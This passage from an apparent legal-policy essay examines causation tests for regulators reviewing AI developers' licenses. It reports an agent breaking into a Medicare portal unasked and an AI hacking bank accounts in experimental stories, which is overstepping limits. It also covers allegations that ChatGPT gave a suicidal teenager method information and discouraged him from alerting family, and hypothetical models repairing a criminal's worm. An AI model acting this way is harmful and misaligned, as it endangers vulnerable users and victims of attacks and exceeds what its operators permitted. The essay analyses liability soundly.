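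The NESS test also works when many contributors each add a little to the harm. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mills each discharged a small amount of sewage into a creek, and the stench made a landowner's property useless. No mill's sewage would have done this alone, and the creek would presumably have smelled just as bad if any one mill had stopped. The court still held that all of them had caused the injury.

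Suppose a hospital's network fails whenever at least five of its servers go down. Attackers take down eight at once, each through a flaw that a different model found. If any one of the models had been missing, seven servers would still have gone down and the network would still have failed, so no model is a but-for cause. But any five of the server failures form a set that was enough to bring down the network, and each of the five was necessary for that set to be enough. Every model found the flaw behind a failure in some such set, so all eight models are causes.

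Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Richard Wright's work on actual causation the most successful and influential recent work in the area. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reported that academics generally accepted the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly did so once they knew of it. Wright is the main advocate of the analysis, so his report on the courts is not neutral.

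*Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) defends the older but-for test. It objects to the use of causal sets in the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, because a court could find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor enough by itself to cause the harm. The 26 mills fit that description, and it seems right that they did not escape liability. The objection is stronger in a license review, because the NESS test does not measure how much each cause contributed. If a worm crashes because of one misplaced bracket, a model that moves the bracket is as much a cause under that test as a model that writes the whole program.

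### Causes that nobody would blame

The but-for test can also count far too many things as causes. The home run in *Burrage* was a but-for cause of the 1 to 0 victory, but so was the league's decision to schedule the game. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that teaches programming so well that a complete novice learns to break into databases and steals the contents of a crypto wallet. The model is a but-for cause of the theft because he could not have done it without the lessons. In another of the paper's examples, a model makes email so easy to send that a malware peddler can reach far more computers.

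Ramakrishnan considers it highly implausible that the developer should be liable in either case simply for having released a model that enabled the crime. Ramakrishnan is objecting to strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Much of the benefit of a general-purpose model goes to people other than its developer, so a developer that had to pay for every misuse would have a reason to withhold abilities that do far more good than harm.

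This argument applies at least as well to licenses. The programming lessons presumably produce many honest programmers for every thief, and a regulator could hardly have prevented the theft without preventing the lessons. The NESS test would not help either, because the lessons were a necessary part of how the theft came about.

The regulator can exclude the programming lessons by asking whether the harm would have happened without the developer's lapse, rather than without the model. It is hard to name anything the developer should have done differently about the lessons, so there is no lapse to correct. Repairing the worm does involve a lapse if a reasonable developer would have trained its model to recognize self-spreading code and refuse to repair it.

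### Weil and Ramakrishnan on proving that the lapse mattered

It is harder to prove that a developer's lapse caused a harm than to prove that its model did. The law professor Gabriel Weil regards this as a serious defect in negligence law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer work, he identifies the requirement to prove negligence as one of the two main shortcomings of current law. He had already rejected the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024).

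According to Ramakrishnan, Weil focuses on what lawyers call tortious-aspect causation, meaning that the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous medical advice, and its developer had skipped safety tests it should have run. The plaintiff has to show that running the tests would have led the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard that prevented the injury. Because nobody can fully trace how the model came to give that advice, this may be very hard to prove. Weil therefore favors strict liability, which would let the plaintiff win by proving that the model caused the injury.

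Ramakrishnan grants that this concern has some merit but thinks Weil overlooks how courts behave. Judges often relax the ordinary rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs, for example by presuming that people would have followed a warning they never received. A plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness can expect some leeway on causation. Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would make fault irrelevant. If it were unclear whether a model had caused a suicide or a cyberattack, judges might still be influenced, without acknowledging it, by how careless the developer had been.

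The two also disagree about what can count as a lapse. Weil argues that some dangerous behavior arises in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. In an English case from 1951, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence that they do not expect that defense to protect them, although it shows only what their lawyers chose to argue.

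If the developer's lapse was releasing the model, correcting the lapse means removing the model, so the regulator does not have to choose between those two versions of the but-for test. This matters more for licensing than for damages, because a license is permission to release.

Weil is probably right that an injured person would struggle to prove what better testing would have changed. But a regulator with access to the developer's systems could add the missing safeguard to the same model and rerun the criminal's conversation to see whether the model still repaired the worm. A determined criminal would have rephrased a request that failed, so the regulator would also have to estimate how often he would have succeeded. The model's opacity would still be much less of an obstacle, because the regulator could observe what the safeguard does without explaining how the model works inside.

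### The version that suits a license review

In a license review, the regulator should first establish that the model's help contributed to the harm. The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test is suited to this step. The regulator should then ask whether the same model would still have given that help with adequate safeguards. This second question focuses the review on the developer's own conduct, which a license condition can change.

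In an ordinary negligence case, the court asks whether the plaintiff would still have been injured without the defendant's negligence. If B and C would have helped the criminal, better safeguards on A would not have saved the hospital, and A's developer would escape liability. A license regulator can consider the help A gave without asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. The developer's failure to prevent that help is evidence about how it runs its business, whatever its rivals were selling.

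Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* similarly separates whether someone contributed to a harm from a limit on liability for defendants who left the victim no worse off. That limit makes sense for compensation but not for a license review. B and C should still affect the remedy. If they would repair the next worm, revoking A's license would protect few hospitals, and a condition on all three developers would do more good.

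If no available safeguard would have stopped A from helping, the regulator should review the decision to release the model. Otherwise a developer could defend itself by showing that its model was impossible to make safe. The programming tutor would still pass this review, because its benefits justify releasing it.

When asking whether the harm would still have happened, the regulator should also imagine all of the developer's lapses corrected at once. In an Alabama case from 1928, a company rented out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court held that the bad brakes had not caused the injury, since working brakes would have made no difference. Wright explains that an omission usually contributes to a harm through the failure of a process that would have prevented it. In the Alabama case, that process was braking, which the driver never began.

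A developer could have two such failures of its own. Its filter for malicious code might be broken, and it might have nobody to read the conversations the filter flags. If the regulator imagines fixing only the filter, nobody reads the warning about the worm, and if it imagines only adding staff, they get no warning to read. Judged separately, neither failure made a difference, so the developer could use each one to excuse the other. With both fixed, the developer might have cut the criminal off before A repaired the worm.

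## Was the model a substantial factor in the harm?

Unlike the NESS test, the substantial-factor test depends on how much a model contributed to the harm, so a regulator can use it to disregard trivial contributions. New York's legislature used the phrase "substantial factor" in its first version of the RAISE Act, and jurors in California hear it in most injury cases. But courts have used it for more than one test, so a regulator needs to know which one it is adopting.

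### One phrase, several tests

Jeremiah Smith, a Harvard law professor, proposed the phrase "substantial factor" in 1911. It caught on partly because the but-for test fails when a harm has more than one sufficient cause, as when two fires burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, adopted the phrase in 1934 and kept it in the Restatement (Second) of Torts in 1965.

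Section 431 of the Restatement (Second) makes negligent conduct a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about and no other rule excuses the defendant. According to the official comment, "substantial" means that reasonable people would regard the conduct as a cause in the everyday sense, "in which there always lurks the idea of responsibility". Section 432 then brings the but-for test back in. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway, except where two forces were each enough to produce it. Section 433 lists what to weigh:

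- the number of other factors and how much effect each had
- whether the defendant set off a force that stayed active until the harm, or only created a situation that was harmless until someone else acted
- how much time passed

This version of the substantial-factor test is mostly harder for plaintiffs to meet than the but-for test. They usually have to prove but-for causation, and they can still lose if the defendant's part in the harm was too slight.

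California adopted the phrase for a different reason. *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) concerned a 12-year-old boy who drowned on a lake trip with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The California Supreme Court concluded that the standard instruction on proximate cause misled jurors, and it told trial judges to use a substantial-factor instruction instead.

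Under the current instruction, CACI No. 430, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The official notes advise judges to omit that sentence in asbestos cancer cases and in cases where each of two causes was enough to produce the harm by itself.

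Whether that optional sentence applies could decide the worm case. If models B and C would have repaired the worm as readily as A did, A's developer has a good defense only if the sentence applies. If a legislature wrote only "substantial factor" into a licensing law, the regulator and the developer would fight over whether the sentence was part of the test.

The American Law Institute dropped "substantial factor" in the Restatement (Third), concluding that the phrase had "proved confusing and been misused". Courts had used it to let plaintiffs recover in two-fires cases, where either fire alone would have caused the harm, to help plaintiffs who could not prove but-for causation, and to excuse defendants who had contributed very little. Some had read "substantial" as requiring more than a but-for cause. The Restatement (Third) instead uses the but-for test for factual cause, with an exception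 for multiple sufficient causes, and treats whether a contribution was too trivial as a separate question about the scope of liability. A regulator could copy that structure and avoid the phrase, but it would still need some way to decide what is trivial.

### What asbestos cases add

Courts have dealt with that problem most often in asbestos litigation. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969, handling products from many manufacturers, and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. Nobody could say which company's fibers had made him ill. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the manufacturers. Because the effects of exposure build up over time, the jury could find that each company's product had been a substantial factor in his illness.

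But counting every fiber would implicate every company whose product was ever in the building. In *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning* (1986), another federal appeals court therefore required evidence that the plaintiff had been exposed to a specific product regularly, over an extended period, and close to where he worked. The Texas Supreme Court went further in *Borg-Warner v. Flores* (2007), throwing out a brake mechanic's verdict because he had no evidence of roughly how much asbestos he had inhaled from the defendant's brake pads.

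California's standard is easier for plaintiffs to meet. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), its supreme court held that a cancer patient can prove causation through expert testimony that exposure to a company's asbestos product was a substantial factor in the patient's *risk* of cancer. The patient need not trace the tumor to that company's fibers. The jury had assigned Owens-Illinois only 1.2 percent of the fault.

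A regulator that treated every use of a model in preparing a crime as a substantial factor would repeat the mistake that *Lohrmann* and *Flores* were meant to prevent. A criminal who plans an attack over several months may well use a chatbot to translate an email or book a hotel. A developer may have a log of every answer its model gave, whereas asbestos fibers from different companies leave no record of what each did in the lung. Where such logs survive, a regulator can examine what help the model gave and doesn't need to estimate a dose.

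### *Paroline* and the size of the remedy

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a harm to which thousands of people had contributed. A woman identified as Amy had been sexually abused as a child, and images of the abuse circulated online for years. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing a collection that included two of the images. A federal statute required him to pay restitution for the losses his offense had proximately caused, and Amy sought about $3.4 million for lost income and treatment costs. Her losses would have been much the same without him, so under a strict but-for test, neither he nor any other single possessor would have owed her anything.

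The Court, by five votes to four, refused to excuse him on that ground, but it also refused to make him pay for all her losses. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, told trial judges to set an amount that reflected the defendant's relative role in the causal process. They could consider how many other offenders had contributed to her losses, whether the defendant had distributed the images or helped produce them, and how many he had possessed. Kennedy called these factors rough guideposts rather than a formula. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that they gave judges no principled way to arrive at a number. In 2018 Congress kept the relative-role standard but set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant, evidently because it did not want to rely on judges' discretion alone.

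*Paroline* did not apply the substantial-factor test by name, but it shows how courts can accept a loose causal link by holding a defendant liable for a small contribution and ordering only a small payment. Comparative fault did the same for Owens-Illinois, which was assigned 1.2 percent of the fault. A regulator can match license conditions to the size of a model's contribution, for instance by requiring closer monitoring of one type of request, but it cannot partly revoke a license. That is a good reason to require a larger contribution for revoking a license than for reviewing it.

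### Four considerations for a regulator

The Restatement (Second) and the asbestos cases suggest considerations that would make "more than trivially" less vague, but those considerations need adapting to a technology that gives people information and carries out tasks.

- **Share of the work.** The regulator should list the steps that led to the harm and identify which ones the model performed. It should weigh them by difficulty, since a one-line correction may matter more than a thousand lines of routine code. If one misplaced bracket had held the criminal up for two months, moving it was a large share of the work.
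- **Specificity.** Help that fits one harmful project counts for more than help that would serve thousands of harmless ones. A programming course is general, while a repair to a particular worm is specific.
- **Duration.** Help that continues for weeks, right up to the harm, counts for more than one answer given a year earlier. A long exchange also gives the developer more chances to notice.
- **Other causes.** The regulator should ask how many other causes there were and how strong each was. It should pay most attention to those that did the same work as the model. A criminal's intent is a strong cause of almost every crime, so giving it much weight here would excuse nearly every model.

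These considerations do not produce a score, and they can conflict, for example when a model gives one highly specific answer in thirty seconds. But if a regulator has to write a paragraph on each, it will find it harder to call the model's role "substantial" on a bare impression, and the developer will have definite findings to contest.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had been using ChatGPT since September 2024, and his parents sued its developer, OpenAI. A law-firm commentary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, notes that the court will have to consider whether OpenAI's alleged failures were a substantial factor in the harm.

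The parents' account of the chatbot's role comes from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, whose allegations no court has tested. Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and began confiding in it about suicidal thoughts in late 2024. From January, it allegedly gave him technical information about methods. His parents allege that it offered to draft a suicide note in his final days and assessed a photograph of his preparations in his last conversation with it. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign and stop him, it urged him not to leave one out. His use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

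OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's answer, which said he had also told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company argued that his misuse of the product had caused or at least contributed to the harm. Its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

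If the allegations are accurate, the specificity and duration of the conversations count heavily against OpenAI. The chatbot responded to one boy's photographs and plans over several months, until a few hours before he died. How much it contributed to his death is harder to judge. Information about methods exists elsewhere, but a book cannot answer a question about a photograph or talk someone out of alerting his family. The chatbot's referrals to sources of help reduce its contribution if they were prominent and sustained. They also suggest that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation, so their weight depends on what came immediately before and after them.

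Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are the strongest part of the defense, but their effect depends on which version of the test the jury hears. If the jury hears the optional sentence in California's instruction, it may have to decide whether Adam would have died anyway, which is almost impossible to know. Without that sentence, a serious earlier illness does not excuse OpenAI. Under CACI No. 431, another standard instruction, a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because some other person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. Misuse does not excuse OpenAI either, although a jury could reduce the damages because of it.

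The parents also have to connect the death to something OpenAI did wrong. They point to February 12, 2025, when the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose steeply afterward, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing is suggestive but weak as proof, because a teenager whose illness was getting worse might also have written more. A regulator with access to OpenAI's records could get much better evidence than Adam's history alone by checking whether conversations about self-harm changed in the same way for other users after that date.

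The case is still a long way from a verdict. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, coordinated it with 11 other suits over the Raines' opposition and paused all of them until a coordination judge was assigned. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT was a cause of Adam's death.

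### How people assign causality to an AI, its user and its developer

California's instruction depends on what a reasonable person would consider a contribution, so it matters how people make that judgment. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability, and rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

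The experimenters varied who chose the goal and who chose the means. In one version, the user orders the AI to hack the bank. In another, the user asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack. They also swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. In the last experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The table gives the average causality ratings. The effect size is the average gap between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

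| Experiment and story | Human | AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 42 | 80 | 0.78 |
| 2. User orders the hack | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| 2. User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 2. AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| 3. AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 83 | 57 | 0.67 |
| 3. AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 92 | 25 to 27 | About 1.8 |
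| 5. User orders the hack, AI described in two parts | 89 | Model 52, tool 57 | Not given for this comparison |
| 5. User asks for money, AI described in two parts | 25 | Model 69, tool 78 | Not given for this comparison |

The paper reports an effect size of 0.28 for the human who decides to hack, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 1.8, which fits the very large gap in the ratings much better.

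When the user ordered the hack, participants thought the losses depended about equally on him and on the AI, but they rated him 20 points higher as a cause. They seem to have judged causation more by who made the choice than by whose contribution the harm depended on. A regulator relying on the same intuition would tend to treat a model that followed instructions as a minor cause of a crime, even if the criminal could not have committed it without the model.

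The fourth experiment added the developer. In the story where the user orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user, with no significant difference, and rated the developer highest on foreseeability. In the story where the AI decides to hack, the developer had skipped the tests, and participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. So people do not seem to discount the developer's causal role merely because it is further from the harm.

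Adding the developer also lowered the user's ratings, especially when the AI had decided to hack, but left the AI's largely unchanged, although nobody had told participants that the ratings must add up to a fixed total. Describing the AI as two components had a similar effect. The user's causality rating in that story fell from 51 to 25, even though he had done the same thing. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two groups of participants, since the researchers recruited them separately and the later group was older on average. But a developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that adding more parties to the story would help the developer.

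All five experiments used the same fictional bank hack. Unlike jurors and officials, the participants had no evidence to weigh, no legal instructions and nobody to argue with. The results are therefore a better guide to first impressions than to verdicts, and they are weak evidence about a case like Adam Raine's, in which the user is the victim. Still, they are a good reason for a regulator to settle the list of parties and describe each one's part in neutral terms before anybody judges whose contribution was substantial.

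### Using the test in a license review

The best argument for the substantial-factor test is that serious harms usually have several causes. Under the test, a regulator can find that a model contributed to a death without denying that illness, family circumstances or another person's cruelty did too. The regulator also doesn't have to guess what a suicidal teenager or a determined criminal would have done without the model. The test also fits the "materially contribute" language already in California's and New York's laws, so a regulator could use one inquiry for both reporting duties and opening a review.

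One objection to the substantial-factor test is that two careful officials could read the same chat logs and disagree about whether the model's help was substantial, with neither making an error. Justice Scalia's complaint in *Burrage* that nobody could say how large a contribution had to be applies fully here. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of which harms would put its license at risk, and "more than trivial" gives it very little guidance. Published decisions would help over time because a regulator, unlike most juries, can explain why it counted help repairing a computer worm but not help translating an email, and then apply that distinction in later cases.

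Hindsight bias is harder to correct. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of the people asked in advance thought a city should take a precaution against flooding. Of those told that a flood had happened, a majority thought the city had been negligent not to take it. An official who knows that a hospital lost its records will find the conversation about the worm more sinister, and the model's help more important, than they seemed at the time. The regulator could ask analysts to rate the help before they learn the outcome, mixing the worm conversation with similar ones that led to no harm. If the analysts don't rate the help with the worm as unusually specific or extensive, the regulator should hesitate to call the model a substantial factor.

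## How much did the model raise the chance or scale of harm?

Whether a model gave material uplift depends on how far it raised the chance, speed or scale of the harm above a stated baseline. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people perform with the model to how similar people perform without it. This can give officials a number to use instead of their impression of the chat logs. But a license review concerns one harm, and applying a result from a group of people to that harm requires assumptions that often fail.

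### Attempts, success, speed and scale

A model can add to harm by leading more people to attempt a crime, helping more of their attempts succeed, speeding up their work, or increasing the damage each success does.

Expected damage is the number of attempts times the success rate times the average damage per success. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to spread a computer worm, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500, the success rate to 3 percent and the cost of each success to $2 million, the expected damage rises to $90 million. That is 4.5 times as much, but a regulator who measured only the success rate would report a 50 percent increase.

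Speed affects the other three. Someone who works faster can make more attempts, or finish before the hospital installs the update that would have blocked the worm.

The number of attempts is the hardest of these to study, because researchers ask every participant in an experiment to try. A model that led people to attempt crimes they would never otherwise have considered could show no uplift in such an experiment. Autonomous agents are an extreme case. Nobody asked OpenAI's agent to break into the Australian Medicare portal, so without the agent there would have been no attempt, and measuring how much it improved a human hacker's chances would be pointless.

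### Three baselines

Medical researchers have to choose a baseline too. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that a trial comparing a drug with a placebo estimates a different effect from a trial comparing it with a drug already known to work. Both comparisons are valid, but a drug can do better than a placebo and still show no benefit over the existing drug.

The same is true of models. Suppose that 100 criminals each have a worm that crashes before it can spread, and that 50 of them can repair it within a month using model A. The table gives invented figures for how many could have done so without A.

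| Baseline | What the criminals may use instead of A | Repairs per 100 | Uplift from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Anything except AI, including hired programmers and criminal forums | 20 | 2.5 times |
| Public sources only | Books, search engines and videos | 10 | 5 times |
| Next best model | Model B | 50 | None |

Neither model provides uplift when the other is the baseline. The regulator therefore attributes nothing to either, as with substitute models under the but-for test, even though together they raised the number of repaired worms from 20 to 50.

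A baseline without AI, like the one in California's exclusion for public information, avoids this problem but is getting harder to create in an experiment. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to keep AI summaries out of the search results for their internet-only group. In another trial, four of the 76 people who were supposed to work without AI admitted to using it occasionally.

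### The marginal-risk argument

Researchers who defend open-weight models have made the strongest case for comparing a model with its alternatives. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a library, restricting the model gives up its benefits and protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

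*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines the defenses already in place. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Examining defenses is useful because a model that doubles the number of fraudulent emails may do little harm if mail filters stop nearly all of them. But the accompanying policy advice allows comparison with either closed models or earlier technologies, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

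*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of the first kind of comparison. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared them with open-weight and closed models already available, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little to intervene after releasing a model's weights.

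*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be valuable, but objects to relying on that comparison alone. If every developer may add a little risk beyond the last release, total risk can grow exponentially. Suppose each release makes attacks 10 percent more likely to succeed than the best model before it. After ten releases, attacks are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, though each developer could truthfully say it had added little. According to the paper, this is especially dangerous for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them, whereas the provider of a closed model can switch it off.

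A comparison made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that people can later weaken a model's protections by fine-tuning it, and recommends fixed triggers for repeating the comparison.

The marginal-risk argument is right about what a restriction can achieve, but it is much weaker at explaining where a past harm came from. A regulator should therefore use the baseline of public sources to attribute a harm, and compare A with B to choose the remedy.

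### From relative risk to a single attack

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts at an attack succeed without a model, and 30 of 1,000 comparable attempts succeed with one. The relative risk (RR) is the rate of harm with the model divided by the baseline rate, here 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5.

The regulator now wants to know whether one of the 30 successful attacks would have failed without the model. If the two groups are comparable, about 20 of the 1,000 attempts made with the model would have succeeded without it. If the model never makes an attempt fail that would otherwise have succeeded, those 20 are among the 30 successes, and the other 10 would have failed without the model. The probability of causation, which is the probability that an attack picked at random from the 30 would have failed without the model, is therefore 10 out of 30, or one third.

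The same reasoning works for any rates. Write *p*₁ for the success rate with the model and *p*₀ for the rate without it. The share of successes that needed the model is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 1 − *p*₀ / *p*₁ = 1 − 1/RR.

If the model instead raises the successes from 20 to 50, the relative risk is 2.5, and the probability of causation is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent.

| Successes per 1,000 without the model | With the model | RR | Successes that needed the model | Probability of causation |
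|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 30 of 50 | 60% |

The formula ignores how common the harm is. A rise from 2 to 5 successes per million attempts also gives 60 percent, but it adds only 3 successes per million attempts, while the rise from 20 to 50 per thousand adds 30,000. So the probability of causation can help explain a particular attack, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

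### The doubling-of-risk rule

Courts have used this arithmetic for decades in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals. As Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology*, a plaintiff has to prove both general causation, which means that the substance can cause the injury, and specific causation, which means that it caused the plaintiff's injury. Studies of groups can establish only general causation, so courts needed a way to draw conclusions about an individual plaintiff from them.

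Many courts settled on a relative risk (RR) of 2. In a civil case the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and 1 − 1/RR, the estimated probability of causation, exceeds 50 percent only when RR exceeds 2. In the rule's best-known application, families claimed that Bendectin, a drug mothers had taken in pregnancy, had caused their children's limb defects, and a federal appeals court refused to admit their experts' testimony (ELR, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, 1995). The court wanted evidence that the drug made the defects more than twice as likely, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's survey of such rulings. The survey also quotes a Texas court that saw no requirement of a relative risk of 2.

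*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual that US federal judges consult on scientific evidence, lists the conditions for the doubling rule. The study must have found a genuine causal effect, and the plaintiff must resemble the people in the study. The substance must have caused new cases of the disease rather than bringing forward cases that would have occurred later. It also must not interact with another cause or protect some people while harming others. The manual's fourth edition came out on December 31, 2025 (Dechert), and its epidemiology chapter keeps much of the old one, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

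Some courts accept a lower relative risk if they can rule out other causes. In an example from Green and colleagues, genetics accounts for half of the cases of a disease that occur without the chemical. If tests show that a plaintiff lacks the gene, a relative risk just above 1.5 may be enough.

A regulator could use the same reasoning about an attacker. In the case where successes rise from 20 to 30, suppose trained programmers account for 10 of the 20 that occur without the model, and the man under investigation has no training. If all the extra successes came from untrained people, their successes doubled from 10 to 20, and the probability that he needed the model is 50 percent, compared with one third when everyone is counted together. A regulator who applied a fixed threshold of 2 to the average for everyone would have ignored his lack of training.

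### When the model also spoils attempts

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) show that 1 − 1/RR equals the probability of causation if the groups are comparable and the model never prevents a success. If the groups are comparable but the model sometimes prevents a success, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on that probability.

The rise from 20 to 30 successes shows why. The model might also have given bad advice that ruined 5 of the 20 attempts that would have succeeded without it. In that case, only 15 of the 30 successes would have happened anyway, and the other 15 needed the model. The relative risk would still be 1.5, but the probability of causation would be 50 percent. If bad advice had ruined all 20, the probability of causation would be 100 percent.

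A relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of causation above one half if the groups are comparable, but the probability can also exceed one half when the relative risk is below 2. Tian and Pearl therefore call the courts' rule a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard. A developer could not fairly treat a relative risk of 1.5 as proof that its model probably made no difference.

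### When the model only saves time

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives a different reason why the formula can give too low a figure. In one example, 24 former soldiers develop leukemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test, and 18 of them would have done so without the radiation. The usual calculation attributes the other 6 cases, or 25 percent, to the radiation.

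That is correct if the radiation caused 6 new cases and had no effect on the other 18. But it may instead have brought every case forward by five years, in which case it harmed all 24 men. Without the radiation, 6 of them would have fallen ill after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would have fallen ill during the 20 years but later than they did. The counts are the same either way, so a larger study could not distinguish the two possibilities. That would require knowing how radiation causes leukemia.

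AI models often save people time, so this problem is likely to be common in license reviews. If a model let all 30 successful attackers finish months earlier, it contributed to all 30 attacks, but the formula still gives one third. The result also depends on how long the researchers wait. If they wait until everyone who would ever succeed has done so, the relative risk can fall to 1 even though the model sped up every attack.

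A regulator has an advantage over an epidemiologist because chat logs may show which step the model performed and when. The regulator still has to decide how much the timing of the harm matters. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before an artillery shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death, whether he would otherwise have lived for ten seconds or seventy years. They suggest measuring the lost time directly whenever it is important. In a simple count of causes, a model that brought an attack forward by an hour would count the same as one that brought it forward by two years, but a regulator should treat them very differently.

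Probabilities of causation for different factors can add up to more than 100 percent. If a man's lung cancer required both asbestos and smoking, each has a probability of causation of 100 percent. Likewise, if a criminal needed model A to write a worm and model B to repair it, the probability is 100 percent for each model. A regulator should therefore not treat the figure as a share of the blame or use it to divide a penalty.

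### When offenders choose for themselves

Researchers assign a model to people in an experiment, while criminals choose for themselves whether to use one. Tian and Pearl constructed an example to show how much this difference can matter. The manufacturer of a painkiller faces a lawsuit over a patient's death. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 died without it, so the formula gives a probability of causation of only 12.5 percent. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who did not.

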